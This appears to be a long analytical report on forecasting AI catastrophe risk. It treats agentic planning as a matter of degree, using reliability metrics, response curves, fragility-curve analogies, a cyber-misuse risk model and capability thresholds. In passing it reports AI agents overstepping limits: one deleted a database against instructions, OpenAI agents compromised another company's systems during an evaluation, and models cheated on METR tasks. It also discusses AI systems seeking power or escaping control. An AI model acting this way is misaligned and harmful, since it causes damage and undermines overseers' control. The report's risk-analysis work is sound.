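There is some evidence that agents have become better at recovering from failed actions. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, by what went wrong. GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 runs, against 2 for o1. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 runs, against 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because o1 failed on harder tasks, and both models are now old. Still, abandoning a task early looks like a lapse in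 execution coherence rather than a lack of skill.

Errors that agents fail to repair often begin early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out those in which an agent corrected itself and went on to succeed. The results therefore don't show that agents never recover, and they give no estimate of r.

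### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that gets several attempts at a task can be judged by whether it succeeds at least once or by whether it succeeds every time. Researchers write these as pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

More attempts raise pass@k and lower pass^k. The gap between them depends on whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time. The erratic planner from the earlier example, which has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, scores 97% on pass@5 and 3% on pass^5. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% on both measures, however many attempts it gets.

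Real agents are in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume it succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks, it would solve about 66% of all these tasks at least once in five tries and 34% all five times, neither of which can be calculated from its single-attempt average of 50% alone.

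Requiring agents to succeed repeatedly shortens their horizon, but less than it would if failures were independent and the hazard constant. According to an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

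### Do more capable agents behave more consistently?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "reliability" more broadly than for the probability of completing a task. The paper first circulated in February 2026, and a later version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers combined twelve measures under four headings:

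- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same results, takes similar actions and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how well it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and faulty tools.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks the rules of the task and how much harm that does.

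The researchers used two benchmarks. They took the 165 validation questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants, which call for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used τ-bench, which simulates customer service, but kept only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that earlier work had verified. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also tried five paraphrases of each task's instructions and made tools fail 20% of the time.

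The average of the first three headings improved only slightly over two years of releases, even though accuracy rose considerably. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Recent models were much better calibrated and broke fewer rules, and most coped well with faulty tools. Consistency remained weak, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs.

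Some of the small models' advantage could also come from consistent failure, which is scored the same as consistent success. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, the consistency of its outcomes is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A small model that can't do a task at all therefore scores 1 on it, and a larger model that sometimes succeeds scores lower. For a risk estimate, going from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding would be an increase in the degree of agency, even though this score falls.

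The study's acknowledged limits are that it used two benchmarks, tested one agent set-up on each, and relied on a language model to judge rule-breaking. Still, it establishes that accuracy can rise a good deal without a matching rise in consistency, so anyone estimating risk shouldn't infer one from the other.

### Which number could stand for the degree?

None of these numbers suits every premise. The table matches each to the place where it would do most good.

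| Number | Where it could enter the estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | Incentives, for work that people check only lightly | Success on much longer tasks |
| 50% horizon | Comparing models on similar tasks | How steeply success falls on either side |
| Success every time in k tries | Incentives, for routine work repeated many times | Occasional success at hard tasks |
| Success at least once in k tries | Power-Seeking and Disempowerment, if failed attempts cost little | Whether a failure alerts anyone |
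| Success rate at a stated length | Any premise, if the length fits the plan in question | Plans longer than the test can measure |
| Outcome consistency | No premise by itself | Whether the agent succeeds or fails |

The success rate at a stated task length is probably the most useful measure, because one curve can provide different values for different premises. The value for Incentives might be the success rate on tasks of a few hours, where measurements exist. The value for Power-Seeking has to be the success rate on plans that last weeks or months, where the two curves for Mythos Preview gave 0.1% and 13%. It would be better to enter that whole range than to choose one curve and report a single figure.

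Even a perfectly measured success rate would cover only part of the degree of agency, because it doesn't measure whether the agent would consider ways to gain power. Also, nearly all the tasks are software tasks, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude. An agent could have a long horizon for debugging code but a short one for persuading people, which would matter especially for Disempowerment.

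## Does a premise that half holds carry half the risk?

Someone who writes "0.5" beside the claim that AI systems will be agentic planners could be stating a credence, meaning that the evidence makes the systems equally likely to plan fully or hardly at all. The number could also be a degree, meaning that the systems will certainly plan, but only half as well as a full planner.

Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, uses people's heights to illustrate the difference between a borderline case and an unknown one. Tek is borderline tall. Someone who knows his exact height may still hesitate to call him tall, and measuring him again wouldn't help. Someone who has never met Tom, the grown son of two old friends, can only guess his height from his parents' heights. Meeting Tom would settle his height, but he might also turn out to be borderline tall. Forecasts about AI resemble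 Tom's case, because we don't know how agentic future systems will be, and we may find out that they plan only partly.

The two meanings lead to different risks. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% if AI systems hardly plan, 2.56% if they plan half as well as a full planner, and 13.3% if they plan fully. These figures, like those in the worked examples below, are invented. Someone with 50% credence in full planning and 50% in hardly any planning should put the risk at 6.7% (0.5 × 13.3% + 0.5 × 0.1%). Someone certain that the systems plan half as well as a full planner should put it at 2.56%.

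These two people should also value evidence differently. A reliable test of how well the systems plan could be very useful to the first person, because it would move their estimate to either 13.3% or 0.1%. It would not change the second person's estimate, because they already know what the test would show.

### Averaging the risk over every degree

Most forecasters will be unsure of the degree and will also think that it may lie somewhere in the middle. The continuous approach handles both. Let d be the degree of agency that AI systems reach, from 0 to 1, and let f(d) be the probability density of d, which is higher where a value is more likely. The total risk is then

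P(catastrophe) = ∫₀¹ P(catastrophe | d) f(d) dd

In words, the overall risk is the average of the risks at each degree, weighted by how likely each degree is. The function P(catastrophe | d) is the response curve. If it takes several numbers to describe agency, d becomes a list of them and f has to give the probability of each combination, since the components may rise and fall together.

With only three possible degrees, the integral becomes a sum:

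| Degree of agency | Probability of this degree | Risk at this degree | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (d = 0) | 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Medium (d = 0.5) | 0.4 | 2.56% | 1.02% |
| High (d = 1) | 0.3 | 13.3% | 3.99% |
| Total | 1 | | 5.04% |

Each risk in the third column could itself be a product of credences in the later premises, judged for systems of that degree.

Using the risk at the average degree, 0.5, underestimates the total risk. It gives 2.56%, about half the correct total, because it ignores the 30% chance of highly agentic systems, which contribute nearly four fifths of the risk. For any convex curve, meaning one that gets steeper as d rises, the risk at the average degree is never higher than the average risk (Jensen's inequality).

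The other shortcut is to multiply the full risk by the average degree, which gives 0.5 × 13.3% = 6.65%. This is too high, because it treats medium systems as if they carried half the risk of highly agentic ones, when they carry only about a fifth. Multiplying by the degree is right in general only if

P(catastrophe | d) = d × P(catastrophe | 1)

The response curve would then be a straight line that starts at zero. A half-true premise carries half the risk if the curve has that shape, but calling the premise half true is no reason to think it does.

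What counts as half also depends on the scale. Halfway between a time horizon of 1 hour and one of 100 hours is about 50 hours if we count in hours, but 10 hours if we count in tenfold increases. If a researcher relabels the medium systems from 0.5 to 0.25, the average degree falls to 0.4, and multiplying it by the full risk gives 5.32% instead of 6.65%. The weighted average remains 5.04%, because relabeling the medium systems doesn't change how likely or dangerous they are. A label of about 0.2 would make the product almost equal to the weighted average, but finding that label requires knowing how risky the medium systems are.

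The probabilities in the table are credences about how agentic the systems turn out to be, not the shares of low, medium and high systems in use. If it were certain that 30% of deployed agents would be highly agentic, the risk could be close to the full 13.3%, because a minority of agents could cause a catastrophe and the harmless majority might not stop them.

### Can a degree of truth serve as a probability?

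Mathematicians and philosophers have worked out rules for claims that are partly true, and some of these rules closely resemble those of probability. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy sets*, introduced sets to which things can belong to any degree between 0 and 1. For the set of numbers much greater than 1, he suggested degrees of 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such an assignment precise but subjective.

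A fuzzy event is one that can occur to a degree. Zadeh (1968), in *Probability Measures of Fuzzy Events*, defined its probability as the average degree of membership, weighted by the probability of each case. If low, medium and high systems have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and count as agentic planners to degrees 0, 0.5 and 1, then the fuzzy event "the systems are agentic planners" has probability 0.5 (0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1).

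This number is a perfectly good average, but multiplying it by 13.3% gives 6.65% again. The mistake is in the second factor, because 13.3% is the risk from full planners only, while the 0.5 includes partial ones. The matching risk is an average in which each case counts in proportion to its probability and its degree of membership:

(0.4 × 0.5 × 2.56% + 0.3 × 1 × 13.3%) / 0.5 = 9.0%

Multiplying this by 0.5 gives 4.50%. The low systems, and the medium ones to the degree that they are not planners, contribute the other 0.54% (0.3 × 1 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 0.5 × 2.56%), which brings the total to the correct 5.04%. A forecaster can therefore use a fuzzy premise in a risk estimate without error, but only if they already know the risk at each degree.

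One can also read the degree itself as a conditional probability, an idea that Zadeh, in *Fuzzy Set Theory and Probability Theory*, traces to a 1966 paper by Loginov. In one version, the degree is the chance that a person who knows all about a system would apply the label to it. A degree of 0.5 for a medium system would then mean that half of informed people would call it an agentic planner. This helps in interpreting a survey, but how people use a label doesn't determine what the system can do.

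Edgington (1997), in *Vagueness by degrees*, assigns vague claims "verities", or degrees of closeness to clear truth, that follow the rules of probability. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, shows how this differs from the more common theories, which give "P and Q" the lower of the degrees of P and Q. Her example is again about height, but it also works for planning. Suppose agents A and B are both borderline planners and A plans slightly better. Under the common rule, "B is an agentic planner and A is not" could be about half true, which is absurd. Edgington multiplies the verity of the first part by the verity the second part would have if we counted the first as definitely true. If we count B as a planner, we must count A as one too, so the claim gets a verity of 0.

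Edgington's rule has the same form as the chain of conditional probabilities in Carlsmith's estimate. But if we entered a verity of 0.5 as the first factor, the later factors would describe what happens once we have decided to count medium systems as planners, and that decision doesn't make the systems any more capable. Decock and Douven (2017) argue that verities may derive from how our concepts relate to each other. If so, we have little reason to expect a system's verity to be proportional to the danger it poses.

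Keefe (2016) raises a further problem for building degrees of truth into credences. Nicholas Smith proposed that a person's degree of belief in a claim is its expected degree of truth, which has the same form as the probability of a fuzzy event. Keefe objects that two people can know all the same facts and still differ in their degree of belief. Bob and Cam may both know Tek's height, and Bob may still be readier to call Tek tall, but Smith's formula gives them the same degree of belief.

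Researchers may disagree in the same way about whether an agent "really" plans. They can avoid much of the dispute by defining d as a measured quantity, such as the success rate on month-long tasks, rather than as the degree to which "the agent plans" is true. Two researchers could then agree on an agent's success rate, and on the risk at that rate, without agreeing on what to call the agent. A commenter on *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (Ngo, 2024) made a similar point. Ngo argues that a claim such as "the shop is 500 metres away" can be partly true, and the commenter replied that the useful quantity in that case is the size of the error, in units of distance.

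### What shape might the response curve have?

In the table below, only the risk from medium systems changes, so the total is always 4.02% plus 0.4 times that risk.

| Shape of the curve | Risk at medium degree | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Step between medium and high | 0.1% | 4.06% |
| Convex (the running example) | 2.56% | 5.04% |
| Straight | 6.7% | 6.70% |
| Step between low and medium | 13.3% | 9.34% |
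| Highest in the middle | 16% | 10.42% |

A nearly straight curve is plausible if d is the share of tasks in which a system plans and each such task adds the same small, independent chance of catastrophe. Halving the number of these tasks would then lower a risk of 13.3% to 6.9%. The result is slightly more than half because a second catastrophe adds nothing to the probability of at least one.

A convex curve makes sense if a system has to succeed at several things to cause a catastrophe. Suppose it must get past three obstacles, and its chance of passing each is proportional to d. The risk is then proportional to d³, so a medium system carries an eighth of the full risk. Long plans have a similar effect. Under Ord's constant-hazard formula, doubling an agent's time horizon from 16 to 32 hours raises its chance of completing a 160-hour plan from 0.1% to 3.1%, about thirty times as much. The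 curve eventually flattens, though. The chance reaches 50% at a horizon of 160 hours and gradually approaches 100% as the horizon grows further.

When an agent can make repeated attempts, a premise that half holds can instead carry more than half the risk. The erratic planner described earlier completes only half its tasks, but if it can retry without penalty, it may be nearly as dangerous as an agent that always succeeds.

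A step in the curve is plausible if one obstacle stops nearly every system below a certain level and hardly any above it. Cascading failures could also produce a step. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems can interact and cause a disproportionate collapse, as when a minor disruption spreads through a highly optimised supply chain. A slightly more capable agent might then do far more damage. Replacing the degree with a cut-off loses less information when the step is sharper.

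The risk can be highest in the middle only if something makes the most agentic systems safer than moderately agentic ones. People might deploy moderately agentic systems widely with little supervision but keep the most agentic ones under strict control. Moderately agentic systems might also attempt to seize power when a better planner would see that the attempt was hopeless. This would explain more attempts, but not necessarily more catastrophes, since hopeless attempts usually fail.

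### How earthquake engineers use response curves

Earthquake engineers have a standard tool, the fragility curve, for relating a cause that comes in degrees to damage that may or may not happen. *Fragility Models*, part of the documentation for the earthquake-risk program OpenQuake, defines the curve as the probability that a structure reaches or exceeds a given level of damage at each intensity of shaking. The curve usually follows a lognormal distribution, so it starts near zero, rises, and levels off near one. Each of four levels of damage, the mildest of which involves minor cracking, has its own curve. A forecaster of AI risk could likewise draw one curve for a trillion dollars of damage and another for disempowerment.

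A fragility curve doesn't show how likely a building is to collapse this year, because it leaves out how often each intensity of shaking occurs. Suppose moderate shaking occurs on average once every 50 years and makes a certain building collapse 2% of the time, while severe shaking occurs once every 500 years and makes it collapse 40% of the time. The yearly rate of collapse is then

(1/50) × 2% + (1/500) × 40% = 0.04% + 0.08% = 0.12%

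Severe shaking is ten times rarer but accounts for two thirds of the collapses. An engineer who considered only typical shaking would miss most of the danger, just as someone who calculated risk only at the average degree of agentic planning would miss most of the danger from highly agentic systems. Engineers also put a value on the damage to turn such rates into expected losses. PNNL (2023), a US national laboratory, describes combining fragility functions with hazard probabilities and consequences this way to compare protective measures for power and water systems at federal sites.

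The curve and the final rate are easy to confuse in conversation. *A Framework for Fragility* (Margalef, Mayoral and colleagues, 2025) lists conditional and unconditional probabilities of failure as separate measures. In the running example, 13.3% is conditional on highly agentic systems and 5.04% is unconditional, so a forecaster who quotes the first figure may agree completely with one who quotes the second.

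Engineers' fragility estimates depend on how they define failure and which measure of shaking intensity they use, according to a technical report by NIST, the US standards institute. A response curve for AI will likewise change if "catastrophe" means a trillion dollars of damage instead of disempowerment, or if d is a 50% time horizon instead of an 80% one.

The earthquake comparison is imperfect because strengthening a building doesn't change how often earthquakes happen, whereas people can respond to dangerous AI systems by building less agentic ones. They can also respond to more agentic systems by adding safeguards, so the risk estimated for each degree of agentic planning has to include the safeguards people would probably have in place at that degree. That estimate is a forecast for a world in which systems reach that degree, and it may differ from the effect of making today's systems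 more agentic while changing nothing else.

### A cyber-misuse model with graded inputs

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied a similar method to AI in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, to estimate how much damage criminals and state hackers would do with AI systems of different abilities. The structure is close to what a graded estimate of catastrophe would need, although the risk comes from people misusing AI rather than from AI systems seeking power, and the graded quantity is hacking skill rather than agency.

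The model covers nine kinds of attack, such as phishing by amateurs and ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each, Murray and colleagues built a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The starting variable is the hardest benchmark task an AI system can complete, so it moves in steps from one task to the next. The benchmarks are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

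The variables that depend on it are continuous. They are the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance of success at each stage of the attack, and the damage from a successful attack. Multiplying them gives the expected loss per year:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Experts provided the curves by giving a best guess for every variable at every benchmark level, along with the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The ransomware model for small businesses alone required 50 sets of estimates per expert, from ten variables at five levels. Nine human experts completed that model, and a language model playing five different experts was used to fill in estimates across the scenarios. A computer then drew values at random from the resulting distributions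 many times to approximate an integral too complicated to solve by hand.

A user of the network can fix the benchmark level or give it a probability distribution, as in the running example. Murray and colleagues note that the distribution could represent either uncertainty about one AI system or a mix of several systems. Their model can handle a mix because it outputs a loss in dollars, and losses from separate attacks add up. An estimate of existential risk gives the probability of a single catastrophe, which isn't a sum of this kind, so the shares of low, medium and high systems can't simply replace the credences in it.

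The estimates give some evidence about the shapes response curves can have. In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss, and AI that could complete all the benchmark tasks increased it further. In some cases the simulated experts described narrow bottlenecks and thought attackers' abilities would increase greatly once AI got past them, which would produce a step in the curve. In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected loss was lower with the AI of 2025 than with no AI at all. The simulated experts thought that mediocre tools would slow skilled attackers down and mislead them. But Murray and colleagues think the dip arose partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the no-AI baseline, so it may not reflect anything about real attackers.

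The human experts' estimates for the small-business ransomware model rose steadily with AI ability, while the simulated experts' went up and down. The human curve isn't necessarily more accurate, because the human experts saw all the benchmark tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give a higher figure for each harder task. They also estimated a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. So a curve's height and shape can depend on whom the researcher asks and how.

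The network is only partly graded. Each stage of an attack either succeeds or fails, and the attack works only if every stage succeeds. Murray and colleagues call this a first-order approximation, since a real attacker might map only part of the target's network or steal only some of the files. They also advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

### Is a curve without data worth drawing?

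If experts disagree this much about cyber-crime, which happens every day, a response curve for AI catastrophe may seem like pure invention. Idaho National Laboratory's *Fragility Curve Library* collects curves for many kinds of infrastructure and hazard, but nobody can collect observed failure rates for a catastrophe that has never happened. Today's less agentic systems can provide evidence about only the lower end of the curve.

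Engineers don't always have records of failures either. ERDC, the US Army's engineering research centre, reviewed the fragility curves that analysts use for flood risk and found four ways of making them: expert judgment, observed data, calculation, or a combination of these. Calculation was by far the most common. This weakens the demand for a record of past catastrophes, but only partly, because engineers can use well-tested physics to calculate when a flood wall will fail, while no comparable theory predicts when an AI system's attempt to gain power will succeed.

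A forecaster who uses a yes-or-no premise also assumes a curve relating risk to the degree of planning, but doesn't show it. Suppose someone assigns a 13.3% risk to agentic planners and 0.1% to all other systems. Their curve has two flat parts with a step between them, and systems that plan to a medium degree must go on one or the other. Grouping them with the non-planners gives a total risk of 4.06%, and grouping them with the planners gives 9.34%. If the forecaster instead intends the figure for planners as an average over partial and full ones, it depends on a guess about how risky the partial ones are and how common they will be, which readers have to identify before they can dispute it.

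This reply doesn't show that an explicit curve is accurate. Three guessed risks may be no better informed than one, and they can look more scientific than they are. But they let a critic object to a particular guess. Murray and colleagues published their figures for the same reason, though they advised against relying on them.

A forecaster who can't defend a particular curve may still be able to defend a claim about its shape. If the risk never falls as agency rises, the risk from medium systems is between 0.1% and 13.3%, and the total is between 4.06% and 9.34%. If the curve also never becomes less steep, the risk from medium systems is at most 6.7%, and the total is between 4.06% and 6.70%. These ranges assume the example's other figures. Each percentage point added to the risk from medium systems raises the total by 0.4 points, compared with 0.3 for highly agentic ones, because medium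 systems are the more likely outcome.

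## Can a threshold turn the degree into a yes-or-no premise?

A forecaster who doesn't want to defend a whole response curve can choose one degree of agency, call every system at or above it an agentic planner, and go back to premises that are either true or false. This loses information, but people can later check who was right about a yes-or-no claim, whereas nobody can score a forecast that AI systems will be "fairly agentic". A company or government can also promise in advance to act when a system reaches the cut-off.

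A cut-off also helps people who disagree to argue about the same claim. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed cut-off when they reviewed definitions of "loss of control" for *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the research organisation Apollo Research. In one incident, an AI system deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. This counts as loss of control on a literal reading of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which defines the term partly as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model. Other definitions apply only if people have no clear path to regaining control. The *Playbook* sets its own lower limit at the level of economic damage that US agencies use to identify national-level events, which excludes the database deletion. It doesn't claim that this boundary is exact, but two people who accept it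 can argue about the probability of loss of control without one of them counting minor accidents.

### The clarity test

These advantages depend on people being able to tell whether a system has passed the cut-off. Decision analysts check this with the clarity test, also called the clairvoyance test. McNamee and Celona (2008), in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, imagine a clairvoyant who can accurately answer any question, even about the future, but has no expertise or analytical skill. A claim passes if the clairvoyant could immediately say whether it comes true. In their example, "production costs in the year 2010" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether to use today's dollars and whether to include depreciation and fixed costs.

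McNamee and Celona say the test is surprisingly difficult to pass, and think unclear definitions do more harm when analysts compare estimates from different people. They had seen a similar problem with words for probability in their seminars for executives, where "unlikely" might mean 20% to 30% to one person and less than 5% to another, and neither would realise they disagreed.

"AI systems will be agentic planners by 2070" fails the test because the clairvoyant, who knows everything the systems will do, would still have to ask how often they must plan, how long the plans must be, and whether to judge a language model alone or together with the software around it. A better version might be "by the end of 2030, an AI system will complete, without human help, at least half of a named set of tasks that take skilled people 160 hours". This version also needs a rule for scoring runs in which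 the system cheats, since METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored such runs.

*Appendix A* of the *Handbook of Decision Analysis* recommends dividing up the possibilities in a way that is both clear and useful, but these aims can conflict, so a clear cut-off can still be a poor one. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main evaluation data, and a later model that began to solve open mathematics problems scored about 0.76.

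"A model with a log-perplexity below 0.7 on this dataset" would pass the clarity test. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to performance on tasks, and that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in how well they plan. Success on month-long tasks is harder to define and measure, but it bears more directly on whether a system could carry out a plan to gain power.

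### Moving the cut

The three-level example used invented figures. Low, medium and high degrees of agency had probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and risks of 0.1%, 2.56% and 13.3%, for a total risk of 5.04%. A forecaster could set the threshold at either medium or high.

| | Cut at medium | Cut at high |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching the cut | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Risk if systems reach it | 7.16% | 13.3% |
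| Contribution from above the cut | 5.01% | 3.99% |
| Contribution from below the cut | 0.3 × 0.1% = 0.03% | 0.7 × 1.506% = 1.05% |
| Total | 5.04% | 5.04% |

The 7.16% is the average of the medium and high risks, weighted by their probabilities, and the 1.506% is the same average for the low and medium risks.

Ignoring the systems below the threshold removes almost nothing from the total if the threshold is medium, but about a fifth if it is high. A chain of premises encourages this omission because the product covers only the cases in which every premise is true. The small amount Carlsmith adds for scenarios outside his premises is a rough substitute for the missing cases. A probability tree would make the omission obvious because, as McNamee and Celona explain, the outcomes at each branching point must cover every possibility without overlapping.

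For any cut c, the full calculation is

P(catastrophe) = P(d ≥ c) × P(catastrophe | d ≥ c) + P(d < c) × P(catastrophe | d < c)

Suppose a critic persuades a forecaster that medium systems don't count as planners. The forecaster raises the threshold from medium to high and lowers the first probability from 0.7 to 0.3, but keeps the old risk of 7.16%. The product is now 2.15%, less than half the correct total, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. The opposite mistake, lowering the threshold to medium but keeping the 13.3% risk that applied to high systems, gives 9.31%.

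A forecaster may move the cut freely, but only if they re-estimate every later probability and keep the branch below the cut.

Even with correct arithmetic, a forecaster who tracks only the yes-or-no premise can miss evidence that changes the risk. Suppose new evidence shifts 0.1 of the probability from medium to high. If the threshold is at medium, the probability of meeting it is still 0.7, but the total risk rises from 5.04% to 6.12%. This matters less if systems on the same side of the threshold are about equally dangerous, which is a reason to put the threshold where the response curve is steepest. In this example, the curve is steepest between medium and high, but a threshold there leaves a lower branch that is too large to ignore. Carlsmith doubted that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger, but a forecaster who includes both branches in the estimate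 doesn't need such a threshold.

### An unknown force and an unknown bar

There are several reasons to expect AI systems to become more goal-directed: such systems are useful to businesses, training might produce them by accident, and incoherent systems might have reason to make themselves more coherent. Grace objects to concluding from this, as people often do before they choose any numbers, that systems will become goal-directed enough to cause a disaster. She argues that these forces have only a finite strength and that some level of goal-directedness would be enough for disaster, assuming that a utility maximiser would cause one and a rock wouldn't. If we know neither how strong the forces are nor what that level is, we can't conclude that they will push systems past it. She imagines a future with many vaguely agentic systems that cause little trouble, and a few at least as agentic as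 humans that make up a small part of the economy.

This is a good objection to anyone who argues directly from "there is pressure to make AI more agentic" to "AI will become agentic enough to be dangerous". It does less damage to a probability estimate, because a forecaster can be uncertain about both quantities at once. Suppose there is a sharp bar, and the forecaster's credence that it is no higher than the low degree is 0.1%, no higher than medium 2.56%, and no higher than high 13.3%. The probability that systems reach it is

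0.3 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2.56% + 0.3 × 13.3% = 5.04%

This is the same sum as in the original example, so we can read a response curve that never falls as a set of credences about where the threshold lies. The calculation assumes that learning how agentic the systems are wouldn't change our view of how high the threshold is.

Settling Grace's objection then requires evidence about how strong the pressure towards agency is and how much agency a catastrophe would take. In 2022 she suggested that demand might mostly be for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which transform an input without trying to bring about an outcome. Companies have since started selling agents that work on a task for long periods, so the pressure towards agency looks stronger than in that scenario. There has been much less progress on how much agency a catastrophe would take. Choosing a measurable cut-off, such as success on 160-hour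 tasks, doesn't answer that question, because the amount needed doesn't depend on which cut-off the forecaster chooses.

### When several cuts are acceptable

Any precise threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. It is hard to explain why a system that can handle 160-hour tasks should count as an agentic planner if one that can handle 150-hour tasks doesn't. Philosophers disagree about how vague words like this work. Supervaluationists call a claim true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise. Epistemicists think the word already has an exact boundary, but that we can't know where it is.

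A forecaster can borrow from supervaluationism without accepting it, by repeating the calculation for each acceptable threshold and reporting the range of results. The superforecaster who submitted separate forecasts for two definitions of strategic awareness did something similar.

If medium and high are both acceptable cuts in the example, the probability that AI systems will be agentic planners ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. This wide range comes entirely from the meaning of "agentic planner". The total risk is 5.04% for both cuts if the forecaster keeps the lower branch, and ranges from 3.99% to 5.01% if they don't. An epistemicist who thought each cut equally likely to be the true boundary would give the premise a probability of 0.5 and also get a total of 5.04%. So the philosophical dispute affects the probability of the premise but needn't affect the estimate of risk.

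The forecaster has to multiply the probability for each threshold by the risk for that same threshold. Multiplying the lowest probability by the lowest risk, and the highest by the highest, would give a range of 2.15% to 9.31%. Both ends of that range are wrong, because each combines the probability for one threshold with the risk for the other.

Vagueness about the outcome doesn't cancel out like this. Carlsmith's running product is 13.5% at a trillion dollars of damage and 5.4% at disempowerment. If someone asks for the probability of "an AI catastrophe" and would accept either meaning, the forecaster should report both numbers, since no later step in the calculation will offset the difference.

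### How AI developers use thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that links its safeguards to what its models can do, includes a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, when given only a high-level goal.

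The second condition is close to a threshold for agentic planning, but only in one domain.

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that this was a preliminary assessment and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. But OpenAI had already paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and had begun to monitor all its agentic applications for risky actions. In practice, OpenAI treated the possibility that Astra had reached the threshold as enough reason to act, without a definite yes or no.

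On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as the first model at the Critical level, and *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits from known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have encountered those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and Astra found and used two unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also escaped a hardened browser's protections and gained full administrative control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

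The conditions would still fail the clarity test. They don't specify how many systems count as "many" or define a "novel" strategy, so the clairvoyant could know every result and still not be able to say whether Astra qualified. Forecasters also need to specify which version of the framework they mean, because Constantin reported on 18 August, between the two announcements, that OpenAI was rewriting it (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

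The designation came with stronger safeguards, and OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber-security capabilities to a group of testers. It is hard to tell how much of this caution was due to the threshold, because OpenAI's agents had recently compromised another company's systems during a cyber-security evaluation. OpenAI says it paused some of its training for two weeks because of that incident.

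A label such as "Critical" also doesn't show how far above the threshold a model is. In November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The rating doesn't show which of the two models is more capable or by how much, so anyone estimating risk from it alone would have to treat them as equally dangerous.

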